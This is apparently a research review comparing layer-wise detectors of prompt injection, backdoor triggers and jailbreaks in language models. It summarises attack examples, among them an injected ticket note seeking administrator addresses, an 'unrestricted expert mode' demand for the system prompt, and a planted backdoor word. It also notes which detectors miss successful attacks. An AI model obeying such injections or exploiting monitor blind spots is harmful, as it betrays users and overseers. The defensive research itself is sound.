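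With the tuned lens, AUROC was close to 1.0 on five of the nine sets and between 0.59 and 0.81 on the other four. A much simpler detector did at least as well as the tuned lens on every set except ARC-Challenge, and far better on MC TACO. It uses a variant of Mahalanobis distance computed from the hidden state at one middle layer. Most of these injections were therefore detectable without following the prediction through the layers.

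The distance uses all the coordinates of one hidden state, while the tuned-lens detector covers every layer but keeps only a few numbers from each. Belrose and colleagues suspected that a combination would do better still, but they did not test one.

### Why some injections were easier to detect

Belrose and colleagues observed that detection was nearly perfect where the attack pushed accuracy well below random guessing. This makes sense because the detector's only input is answer probabilities, so an injection that barely changes them leaves little to detect. On BoolQ, accuracy fell from 67% to zero, so the model gave the planted answer every time. On SciQ, the model still answered 63% of the questions correctly, and the AUROC was at most 0.64.

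Two datasets do not fit this pattern. On MC TACO, the injection ruined the model's performance, but the tuned lens detected it only moderately well. On SST-2, detection was perfect although accuracy fell only to 49%, so the detector must have ranked injected reviews as anomalous even when the model still labelled them correctly.

A changed answer would not be suspicious in itself, at least for yes/no questions, since "no" is as ordinary as "yes". The probabilities must have been unusual in some other way. Perhaps the model gave an unusually high probability to an answer the prompt had just stated.

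It is also unclear how much the earlier layers contributed, because the vector extends to the end of the network, where the lens's prediction is nearly the same as the output, and the experiment did not include a detector that uses only the output probabilities for comparison. The tuned lens is also not ideal for finding the layer at which one answer replaces another. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step. A planted answer could therefore appear in the lens's readings before the model has otherwise computed it.

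The clean prompts had nothing in place of the injected sentence, so the detector may have reacted to the extra text rather than the attack. A fairer control would insert a harmless sentence of the same length. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a similar shortcut in the standard tests for probes that monitor AI agents, where simple statistics about a conversation, mostly position, reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

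### The same test on newer models

In August 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and on two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They added a tenth set, of logic questions, and left out the solved examples that had preceded each question. They also used a cheaper lens with far fewer numbers to train, because a full tuned lens for the largest model would have needed too much memory. These are the average AUROCs with local outlier factor:

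| Lens | Questions | GPT-2 | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 3, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuned lens | Five easy sets | 0.992 | 0.997 | not trained |
| Cheaper trained lens | Five easy sets | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Logit lens | Five easy sets | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Full tuned lens | All ten sets | 0.846 | 0.898 | not trained |
| Cheaper trained lens | All ten sets | 0.834 | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Logit lens | All ten sets | 0.844 | 0.920 | 0.862 |

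On the five "easy" sets, where detection was nearly perfect in 2023, every trained lens again averaged at least 0.99, as did the logit lens, which needs no training. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens's large advantage in the original experiment appears to be specific to Pythia models. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the logit lens had the best average over all ten sets. With the largest model, the trained lens outscored the logit lens on knowledge questions, by 0.80 to 0.68 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 to 0.56 on SciQ, but that comparison used only 200 questions per set.

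The choice of lens affected where an answer appeared to settle much more than which prompts were flagged as anomalous. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the full tuned lens put the prediction depth four to five layers earlier, on average, than the trained lenses that need less compute. Yet their AUROCs were within 0.005 of each other on most sets, so the detectors evidently do not depend on locating the settling point accurately.

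Detection was weak on the knowledge questions (ARC, SciQ and the logic set) with every lens. Yet on the median question set, the attack now switched the model to the planted answer in 93% of cases on the smaller Llama and 100% on the larger one. This casts some doubt on the idea that successful attacks are easy to detect, but does not refute it, because the median does not show how often the attack worked on the knowledge questions.

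The format of the answers may be a better explanation. In the five easy sets, the possible answers are the same few labels every time, such as "yes" and "no", and their probabilities on clean prompts probably stay within a narrow range. The options in a science quiz are new words for each question, some common and some rare, so even clean prompts should produce widely scattered probabilities, and an injected prompt has to be much stranger to stand out. If this is the reason, the method would be even harder to use on open-ended requests, which have no list of possible answers to track.

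### Successful and failed attacks

Every injection in these experiments used nearly the same sentence, so the experiments cannot show whether some wordings are both more effective and harder to detect. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, used a more varied set of 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each prompt contained a task, such as summarizing a document, followed by outside content with an injected instruction. An AI judge found that the model's reply carried out the injected instruction in 800 cases on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The researchers raised both numbers by replacing some failed attacks with stronger versions.

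One of the five detectors used the Jacobian lens, which replaces the remaining layers with an average linear approximation of their effect. The lens outputs words that the model is disposed to produce, such as words related to attacks. A probe trained on clean and injected prompts turned these outputs into a score. On Qwen, the score separated failed attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.850, and successful attacks from harmless prompts with 0.753. The gap was much larger on Gemma, where the AUROC was 0.788 for failed attacks and 0.519 for successful ones, barely better than guessing.

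Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to recognise and reject. One of the failed attacks on Qwen demanded an "unrestricted expert mode" and the hidden system prompt. A successful one was an internal note in a support ticket about travel expenses that asked for administrator addresses and default account names instead of a summary. The detector also used hidden states from the model's reply, which may have widened the gap, because a model that resists an attack sometimes comments on it. In one failed attack, Gemma's reply described the document's author as using jailbreak techniques.

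The successful and failed attacks also differ in wording and source, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of success. It also evaluates a trained probe rather than an outlier detector. Still, it shows that a high overall AUROC can come mostly from detecting attacks that would have failed anyway, which are the ones a monitor least needs to catch.

### A trigger in a backdoored model

A backdoor trigger also changes the model's answer, but it doesn't have to contain an instruction. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA 3-8B to label any film review as positive if it ended with the word "random". The trigger worked 95% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 97%.

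They applied the tuned lens at the position where the model gives its label. In the last layers, the top prediction had a lower probability on reviews with the trigger than on clean ones. To put a number on this, they defined a "mean emergence depth" over the last $n = 10$ of the model's $L = 32$ layers:

$$\mathrm{MED} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=L-n+1}^{L} i\,P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of the top prediction at layer $i$. It was higher for clean reviews, and the difference was highly significant ($p \approx 5 \times 10^{-10}$, with 100 reviews in each group).

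Despite its name, the measure depends on confidence as well as depth. The result is 27.5 if the top prediction has a probability of 1 in all ten layers, 13.75 if the probability is 0.5 throughout, and 15 if it is 0 through layer 27 and 1 from layer 28 on. A low value can therefore mean a late prediction or a less confident one. Ge and colleagues interpret their results as late emergence, but the measure alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

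Either interpretation would fit a conflict between the trigger and the rest of the review, since words like "bleak" favour one label and the trigger favours the other. The p-value is tiny, but if both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, it would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.74, which is less impressive for a monitor. Some of the difference could also come from the oddity of the added word rather than the backdoor, because the clean reviews had no extra word at the end.

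### Uncertainty along the prompt

The detectors described so far read the prediction at the point where the model is about to answer. A study from June 2026 instead reads a prediction after every token of the prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used the logit lens to compute the entropy of the next-token prediction at token position $t$ and layer $\ell$:

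$$H_t^{(\ell)} = -\sum_v p_t^{(\ell)}(v)\,\ln p_t^{(\ell)}(v).$$

Here $p_t^{(\ell)}(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is. It is 0 if one token is certain, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 2.30 if ten are.

For a chosen layer, this gives a sequence of entropies from the start of the prompt to its end, and the detection score measures whether they tend to rise or fall. The score never compares one layer with another, so a strong trend is not layerwise instability in the sense used here.

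The study uses several trend scores. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of pairs of positions in which entropy rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, one pair rises and nine fall, so $\tau = (1-9)/10 = -0.8$. A simpler score, monotonicity, is the share of steps between adjacent positions that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is downward, the example scores 3/4.

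Nikolenko and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b on three collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) and two of harmless prompts (UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak). They chose a depth about 69% of the way through the layers because it gave the best average results across the three models. At that depth, the average AUROC of monotonicity was 0.941 on Llama, 0.941 on Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. Kendall's $\tau$ was less accurate on average but more consistent across models, at 0.798, 0.752 and 0.796.

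Entropy tends to fall over the course of a harmful prompt on Llama and Qwen, but it tends to rise on Gemma. The scores require no training, but finding the direction for each new model takes examples of harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues add that further fine-tuning could change the direction.

The positive examples in this jailbreak study are harmful requests, many of them undisguised, and the researchers did not check whether any made a model comply. The Llama and Gemma versions tested are also base models, which have not been given the refusal training that a jailbreak is meant to defeat. The results therefore concern the difference between harmful requests and everyday prompts, not the effect of successful manipulation.

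### Could prompt length explain the trend?

A model has little context at the start of a text, so its predictions there may be unusually uncertain. Suppose entropy falls steadily over the first ten positions and then fluctuates at a lower level with no trend. In a prompt with 12 positions, entropy is lower at the later position in almost every pair, and $\tau$ is about −0.98. In a prompt with 200 positions, most pairs lie in the part with no trend, and $\tau$ is only about −0.10. The two prompts would get very different scores even if both were harmless.

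Length could affect monotonicity as well. The main text of the study defines monotonicity as a share of steps, but an appendix defines it as the total size of the upward changes in entropy divided by the total size of all changes. A sample prompt with a $\tau$ of −0.673 has a monotonicity of 0.297, which fits the appendix better. Under that definition, monotonicity tends to get closer to one half as prompts get longer. If entropy goes from 8 to 4 and the average size of a step is 2, monotonicity is 0.40 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 100.

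The results by layer give more reason for suspicion. On Llama, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4, almost as high as the 0.941 at layer 22. The highest entropy in the prompt, which does not measure a trend, reached 0.930 at layer 0. A maximum can only stay the same or rise as tokens are added, so it too depends on length. These figures fit poorly with the researchers' conclusion that the signal lies mainly in trends and in the intermediate layers. Kendall's $\tau$ on Llama fits that conclusion better, rising from 0.604 at layer 4 to 0.842 at layer 26 before falling to 0.724 at the last layer.

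The study has no baseline that uses length alone, so it cannot rule out length as the explanation. The evidence doesn't prove that length is responsible either, and topic or style could also matter. Nikolenko and colleagues list comparisons with length, topic and hidden-state probes as future work.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

As a harder control, Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the everyday prompts with the benign part of JailbreakBench, which contains harmless prompts worded much like harmful ones. Examples include a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief and a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. Kendall's $\tau$ did no better, with averages between 0.320 and 0.417.

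Against StrongREJECT, the AUROC was 0.090 on Llama and 0.123 on Qwen, so the harmless prompt scored as more suspicious than the harmful one about nine times out of ten. The score still separated the two groups well, but in the wrong direction. The researchers attribute the collapse to overlap between the groups, and conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together and not whether it is harmful. But overlap alone would give an AUROC close to 0.5.

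Differences in prompt length would produce this pattern. The borderline prompts and AdvBench's requests are typically one short sentence, while StrongREJECT's requests tend to be longer. If short prompts score as harmful, StrongREJECT should be the collection that is hardest to separate from everyday prompts and most often ranked below the borderline prompts. Monotonicity gave both results on Llama and Qwen.

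Nikolenko and colleagues describe the result as a diagnostic rather than a failure, because most prompts sent to an assistant are routine. But a deployed monitor would also receive questions about medicines, crime fiction and computer security, and on such prompts the trend scores would raise false alarms more readily than they would catch harmful requests.

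## Do jailbreak prompts move between harmful and harmless regions?

The entropy trends that Nikolenko and colleagues studied failed on borderline prompts, so it may help to compare each prompt with known harmful and harmless examples. A jailbreak usually surrounds a harmful request with other text, so its hidden states might lie near those of harmful prompts at some layers and near those of harmless prompts at others.

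Two detectors from 2026 build on this idea, but their designers describe nearly opposite patterns. One team found that jailbreaks swing between the harmful and harmless regions, while benign prompts stay near other benign prompts. The other found that harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, move steadily in a harmful direction, while benign prompts stay flat or oscillate. If both teams are right, the pattern must depend on how they measured it or which prompts they used.

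### Ranking the nearest harmless prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector that finds oscillating jailbreaks, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. MTK starts from a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The malicious prompts are plain harmful requests, so the method needs no examples of jailbreaks. The benign prompts are 600 ordinary instructions and 200 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

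The model processes every reference prompt once, and MTK stores the hidden state of the last token after each layer. For a new prompt, it sorts all 1,600 references at each layer by their distance from the new hidden state. It then finds the ten nearest benign references and averages their positions in the sorted list:

$$r_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b \in N_\ell(x)} \mathrm{position}_\ell(b),$$

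where $N_\ell(x)$ is the set of those ten references. If the ten nearest references of any kind are all benign, the average rank is 5.5. If benign and malicious references are evenly mixed around the prompt, it is about 11, and if every malicious reference is closer than any benign one, it is 805.5. Using ranks makes the layers comparable. If every distance doubled from one layer to the next, the ranks would stay the same.

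Finally, an isolation forest learns the typical rank sequences of benign prompts. Belrose and colleagues used the same algorithm on their tuned-lens readings. The designers set the threshold to allow a 5% false-alarm rate on benign prompts.

Here is an example for a model with five layers, in which all the ranks are invented:

| Invented prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
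| Ordinary question | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Jailbreak | 11 | 45 | 8 | 70 | 7 |
| Plain harmful request | 12 | 40 | 90 | 150 | 200 |

Suppose ordinary prompts almost always have ranks below 15. The jailbreak looks normal at layers 1, 3 and 5, so a detector that read only the last layer would miss it. At layers 2 and 4 its rank is far above 15, so the forest gives it a high anomaly score.

The plain harmful request would also get a high score, although its ranks only rise. Like the curve score of Dadalto and colleagues, the forest does not use the order of the layers. MTK therefore detects unusual ranks at any depth, whether or not the prompt moves back and forth, so good detection results do not show that jailbreaks oscillate.

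### Results on attacks and borderline prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They used ten kinds of attack, including meaningless-looking suffixes found by a gradient search (GCG), readable prompts generated by a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN), persuasive appeals, and translation into Zulu. For each attack, they compared 500 jailbreaks with 500 benign prompts.

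MTK's average AUROC was 0.940. It was lowest for one template-based attack on Vicuna, at 0.835, and highest for AutoDAN on Mistral, at 0.990. Compared with seven other detectors, MTK had the best score in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. It also transferred to two models that accept images, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.924.

The results depend somewhat on the choice of references. With the same malicious references, replacing one source of benign prompts with another lowered the AUROC on Llama 2 from 0.929 to 0.818. On three attacks, the average was 0.838 with 200 references of each kind, 0.938 with the standard 800, and 0.906 with 1,600. It is odd that 1,600 did worse than 800, and the standard setting may have scored highest partly because it was chosen on these attacks. The jailbreaks are also not fully separate from the references, because the researchers built them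 from requests in AdvBench, which also supplied 100 of the malicious references. Some jailbreaks may therefore contain a request that is already among the references.

MTK detects far fewer attacks when the false positive rate is kept low. On GCG attacks, it caught 93% at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. All four language models date from 2023 or 2024 and are very small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the same settings work on a frontier model.

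The test on borderline prompts is the most relevant to the problem that defeated the entropy trends. It used GCG attacks on Llama 2, with the thresholds set on ordinary prompts. The researchers then retrained the competing detectors with extra borderline prompts labelled as benign, to see whether this would close the gap:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Borderline prompts flagged | Attacks caught after retraining | Borderline prompts flagged after retraining |
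|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| SmoothLLM (alters the prompt at random and compares the replies) | 95% | 6% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| HiddenDetect (compares hidden states with a refusal direction) | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SelfDefend (asks GPT-3.5 about the prompt) | 99% | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% |

MTK did best overall, though SmoothLLM nearly matched it before retraining. This is surprising because SmoothLLM had an AUROC of only 0.551 on the same attack and model in the main test, and a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a 6% false positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.89. The two tests drew benign prompts from different collections, which may explain the difference but makes the ranking of the detectors less certain.

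The borderline prompts behind the 2% figure come from OR-Bench, which also supplied a quarter of MTK's benign bank. A new OR-Bench prompt probably has other OR-Bench prompts among its nearest neighbours, which would explain why MTK flagged fewer borderline prompts than ordinary ones. The result shows that MTK can learn to accept a familiar style of borderline prompt. Testing whether it separates harmless intent from alarming wording more generally would require borderline prompts from a source that isn't in the bank.

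Zhang and colleagues also excluded borderline prompts that the model refused. They argue that no detector based on the model's internal states could recognise these prompts as benign, because the model treats them as harmful. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how many more answers users would lose to the detector, since the model would not have answered these prompts anyway. But it removes the cases in which harmless and harmful prompts are hardest to tell apart.

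### A harm direction at every layer

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, gives the opposite description. Unlike MTK, its detector, HERALD, is a supervised classifier. It was trained on prompts labelled harmful or safe, including jailbreak-style prompts.

At each layer, HERALD finds the direction that best separates the two groups of hidden states:

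$$v_\ell \propto S_\ell^{-1}\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{harm}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}\right).$$

The difference between the two averages points from safe to harmful. Multiplying by the inverse of $S_\ell$, which describes how much prompts vary within each group, makes the same correction for normal variation as Mahalanobis distance. The harm score at a layer is the cosine of the angle between the prompt's last hidden state and this direction:

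$$p_\ell(x) = \cos\angle(h_\ell(x), v_\ell).$$

The sequence of scores then becomes seven numbers:

- the score at the last layer
- the average score over all layers
- the total rise from the first layer to the last
- the curvature, which is the average size of the change from one step to the next
- the monotonicity, which is the share of steps that go up
- the onset layer, where the score first exceeds a threshold
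- the score at the onset layer

If the scores at five layers are 0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40, and the threshold is 0.25, the monotonicity is 1, the total rise is 0.40 and the onset layer is 4. If the scores are instead 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, 0 and 0.01, two of the four steps go up, so the monotonicity is 0.5, and the score never reaches the threshold. A neural network with fewer than 300 parameters turns the seven numbers into a decision.

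On Llama 3.1 8B, average monotonicity was 0.83 for jailbreaks, 0.79 for direct harmful requests and 0.49 for benign prompts. For a typical jailbreak, the score rose in about 26 of the 31 steps between the model's 32 layers. For a benign prompt it rose in about 15, roughly as many as in a sequence with no trend.

Mohammad and Bayazıt report F1, which is high only if a detector catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. They averaged the F1 for harmful prompts and the F1 for safe ones, on a scale up to 100. The guard models in this comparison are separate language models trained to classify prompts:

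| Detector | Average F1 over eight collections | F1 on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2 7B | 89.3 | 98.4 |
| HERALD on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 95.8 |
| HERALD on Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| HERALD on Qwen3 8B | 84.7 | 92.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (guard model) | 84.4 | 96.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 90.3 (published as 87.8) | 96.4 |

The eight scores listed for Llama Guard 3 average 90.3, which is higher than HERALD's average on any model, but the published average is 87.8. HERALD beat every guard model on WildJailbreak only with OLMo2, according to Mohammad and Bayazıt's own figures, although they write that it did so with all four language models. HERALD is still impressive for its size, since it needs only about one stored vector per layer and the guard models have billions of parameters.

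WildJailbreak shares source material with HERALD's training data. On 412 WildJailbreak prompts chosen for low overlap with that data, HERALD's F1 on OLMo2 fell to 95.7, while Llama Guard 3 scored 94.8. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, HERALD scored 95.8 with its usual training data and 87.3 when trained only on data from a different collection.

### Why the harm score rises

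Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the rise to the way jailbreaks conceal their intent and reveal it gradually. But that gradual reveal happens across the words of the prompt, not across the layers. HERALD reads only the last token, where the model can draw on the whole prompt from the first layer on. Concealment should also make a harmful request take longer to recognise, yet Mohammad and Bayazıt found that on Llama the harm score crossed the threshold at layer 7.4 on average for jailbreaks and at layer 14.2 for direct requests. Perhaps the early layers respond to the typical wording of a jailbreak before later layers identify what it asks for.

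A simpler explanation for the rise is that harmful and safe prompts become easier to separate with depth. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports that linear probes for harmfulness were 76% accurate in shallow layers and up to 93% accurate in later ones. HERALD fits a new direction at each layer, so the harm score can rise because each direction separates the groups better than the last. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* assumes in its theoretical argument that separability does not decrease with depth.

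The flat line for benign prompts depends partly on the choice of zero point. HERALD measures angles from the origin of the space, not from the midpoint between the two groups. Depending on the zero point, the same 0.4 increase in separation can appear as the harmful average rising by 0.4 while the benign average stays still, or as each moving by 0.2 in opposite directions.

The harm direction seems to affect the model's behaviour. Mohammad and Bayazıt took 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refuse and removed the direction from the hidden states at the layer where the harm score rises most steeply. Llama's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61%. Removing the direction at layer 4 lowered the rate only to 89%, and removing it at layer 30 lowered it only to 88%. This is evidence that the model uses the harm information in its middle layers, but not that the shape of the whole harm-score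 curve affects its decision.

### How much the changes between layers add

According to the HERALD paper, the shape of the curve reveals more than its endpoint. On OLMo2, the last layer's harm score alone gave an average F1 of 87.8, compared with 89.3 for all seven features. Adding the average score and the total rise to the last-layer score raised F1 to 88.5, so monotonicity, curvature and onset account for the remaining 0.8 points. On WildJailbreak, the full set of features raised F1 from 96.3 to 98.4.

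These gains are about as large as the inconsistencies in the data. Adding features one at a time until only onset is missing gives an average of 89.1, but removing onset from the full set gives 88.4, even though the two feature sets should be the same or nearly so. A control with random directions in place of the fitted ones still reached 79.9. The fitted directions clearly help, but harmful and safe prompts in these collections apparently differ in so many ways that even random directions in the hidden states can separate many of them.

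In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested more broadly what kind of information the layers provide, using nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven collections of safe and unsafe prompts. At each layer, they measured which side of a boundary between the safe and unsafe groups a prompt was on and how far it was from it. They did this in three ways, using the average hidden state of each group, the eight nearest neighbours in each group, and a trained linear classifier.

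They sorted the resulting features into three groups. Position features describe how far a prompt is on the unsafe side and at how many layers. Change features add up its movements towards the unsafe side. Shape features include the first crossing of the boundary, the variability of the steps and how direct the path is. The table compares detection on all seven collections with detection on the three hardest, each left out of training in turn:

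| Features used | AUROC, all collections | AUROC, hardest collections left out | Detection rate there at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.954 | 0.821 | 29.8% |
| Change | 0.900 | 0.781 | 27.2% |
| Shape | 0.851 | 0.690 | 16.7% |
| Position and change | 0.955 | 0.823 | 30.4% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

Change features work fairly well alone but add almost nothing when combined with position features. This makes sense, because a prompt that ends up far on the unsafe side usually had to move there. The shape features, which would register a path that swings back and forth, are the weakest. Reading many layers still helped, since all the features together caught 75.0% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 68.6% for the best single-layer probe, which had an AUROC of 0.941. Sim and Park conclude that the useful signal is mainly a prompt's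 persistent position on one side of the boundary.

Jailbreaks may be a partial exception. When Sim and Park left WildJailbreak out of training, the best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.835 on it, compared with 0.965 for a combination of linear scores from all layers and 0.990 for Geometry-Lite. A recurrent network that received only the changes between layers reached 0.984. This does not prove that movement matters, because the network could have recovered much of the position by adding up the changes. But the table combines all kinds of unsafe prompts, so shape features might be more useful for jailbreaks than the averages suggest.

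### Which prompts oscillate?

The two teams' descriptions of benign prompts are easy to reconcile, because a prompt can fluctuate on HERALD's measure and stay in place on MTK's. HERALD's measure, monotonicity, counts the direction of each step and ignores its size, so a harm score that wobbles by 0.01 around zero counts as oscillating. MTK would not register so small a movement as long as the nearest references remained benign.

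To show that jailbreak prompts oscillate between the malicious and benign regions, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the rank of the nearest malicious reference from that of the nearest benign one. A positive difference means that the prompt is closer to a malicious reference. For AutoDAN jailbreaks, the difference crossed zero repeatedly, leaning towards the malicious side around layers 16 to 20 and the benign side after about layer 22. The evidence is the distribution of values across prompts at each layer. If the majority is on different sides at two layers, some prompts must have crossed, but these distributions don't show how often any single prompt did.

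The crossings can also exaggerate small movements. One of the two nearest references always has rank 1, so the difference between their ranks is never zero. If the nearest benign reference is at a distance of 10.0 and the nearest malicious one is at 10.1, a tiny shift can reverse their order. A prompt about equally far from both groups could therefore appear to switch sides repeatedly while hardly moving.

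This would happen if jailbreaks had a region of their own, away from both kinds of reference. In a simplified space with two coordinates, the benign references might be at (1, 0) and the malicious ones at (−1, 0). A jailbreak that passes through (−0.1, 1), (0.1, 2) and (−0.1, 3) is then nearest to the malicious, benign and malicious references in turn. If a detector had been trained on jailbreaks labelled as harmful, its harm direction would point largely upwards, and the prompt's position along it would rise steadily from 1 to 3 even as the nearest reference kept changing. HERALD uses angles instead of positions, but the principle is the same.

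*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for this picture. It examined a disagreement between earlier studies over whether jailbreaks move from the harmful to the benign region gradually or abruptly. The studies on both sides had used fewer than 100 prompts of each type. Gao and colleagues used 32,507 prompts and seven kinds of attack on Vicuna 7B, and found that jailbreaks formed distinct regions that overlapped little with plain harmful requests. The separation began in the lowest layers and continued through the network.

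These regions come from a two-dimensional map of hidden states that have thousands of coordinates, so some distances are inevitably distorted. Harmful and benign prompts overlap on the map at most layers, although probes using all the coordinates can separate them well. Jailbreaks are closest to benign prompts in the map's middle layers and partly overlap the harmful region in the deep ones, which is almost the reverse of the AutoDAN pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe. So the layer at which a jailbreak seems to move between the regions probably depends on the model, the attack or the measure.

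The choice of prompts could also contribute. Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the oscillation applies to successful jailbreaks, in which the wrapper suppresses the signs of harm that would trigger a refusal. HERALD's harmful examples include plain requests and attacks that the model refuses. A failed jailbreak might keep moving in the harmful direction while a successful one turns back in the later layers. This would fit Gupta and Tembey's finding that their probe detected failed prompt injections more easily than successful ones. This is a guess, because neither team compared successful and failed attacks in this way.

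The difference in reference points seems the best explanation for now, since it can produce both patterns from the same prompts. Applying both measures to one set of jailbreaks, split by whether the model complied, would test it directly. If the explanation is right, adding jailbreaks to MTK's malicious bank should remove most of the oscillation.

### Models with no refusal to overcome

Both teams' explanations involve the model recognizing harm, and Zhang and colleagues describe a tug-of-war between the harmful request and the text wrapped around it. Models without refusal training are therefore a useful check on both explanations.

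Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared jailbreaks with benign prompts in eight models. Three were base models, one had its refusal behaviour removed, and one, Mamba, is not a transformer. For each layer, they stacked the hidden states of all prompts into a three-dimensional array (a tensor) indexed by prompt, token position and coordinate. They then approximated the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

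$$X_{n,t,d} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{n,r}\,b_{t,r}\,c_{d,r}.$$

Here $b$ and $c$ describe where each pattern appears among the tokens and coordinates, and $a_{n,r}$ is the strength of pattern $r$ in prompt $n$. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers per layer, which a small classifier learns to use to distinguish jailbreaks from benign prompts.

The classifiers separated the two groups well in all eight models, starting in the early layers. A conflict between complying and refusing cannot explain this result in the base models. The jailbreaks were mostly prompts that assign the model a persona, set up a role-play or tell it to ignore its rules. Such prompts have a distinctive style and are often long, so the classifiers may have detected the style or the length. The study included no automatically optimized attacks, such as GCG, and its results do not show whether the classifiers would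 detect a jailbreak written in plain, short sentences.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used the scores to disrupt jailbreaks. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals, they skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still received a proper answer. Garbled or broken-off replies to jailbreaks counted as successes, so the model did not necessarily regain any ability to refuse. The researchers do not claim that the flagged layers cause the harmful behaviour. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers would show whether the choice of layers matters or whether skipping almost any layers would spoil the reply.

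## Can one score over all layers catch several kinds of attack?

MTK and HERALD learn from both harmful and harmless prompts, and were designed to detect jailbreaks and harmful requests. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) proposed Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a detector that learns only from ordinary prompts and applies the same score to jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoor triggers. They reason that an ordinary prompt's hidden state changes in small, coherent steps, and that any of these attacks makes it change course abruptly. LCF tests the idea of layerwise instability quite directly, because it starts from the change in hidden state between consecutive layers.

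### From steps to a single score

LCF uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model writes anything. The step at layer $\ell$ is

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell.$$

Since a transformer layer adds to a running sum, this difference is simply the layer's own update. A large step is therefore not suspicious in itself, because some layers make large updates on every prompt. To learn what is normal, LCF records the steps on 200 clean prompts and computes the average $\mu_{\ell,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\ell,d}$ of each coordinate $d$. The layer score measures how far a new step is from the average:

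$$s_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_d \left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,d}-\mu_{\ell,d}}{\sigma_{\ell,d}}\right)^2}.$$

This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates, because 200 prompts would be far too few to estimate them. Suppose a step has two coordinates, the normal step is (1.0, 0.2), and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05. An observed step of (1.5, 0.4) deviates by 0.5 and 0.2, or 1 and 4 standard deviations, so the layer score is $\sqrt{1+16} \approx 4.12$. The second coordinate contributes much more to the score even though it moved less. Min and colleagues want this effect because they believe attacks show up mainly in directions that hardly vary on ordinary prompts.

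In a real model, many coordinates have to deviate before the score moves much. A step in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so an ordinary score is around $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. One coordinate that is off by four standard deviations raises it only to about 64.1.

Layer scores differ in scale, so LCF converts each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that layer's usual score. If ordinary prompts in the small example score 1.3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.6, then 4.12 becomes a z-score of 4.7. The final score combines the z-scores of all layers, listed in a vector $z$:

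$$D = \sqrt{z^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} z}.$$

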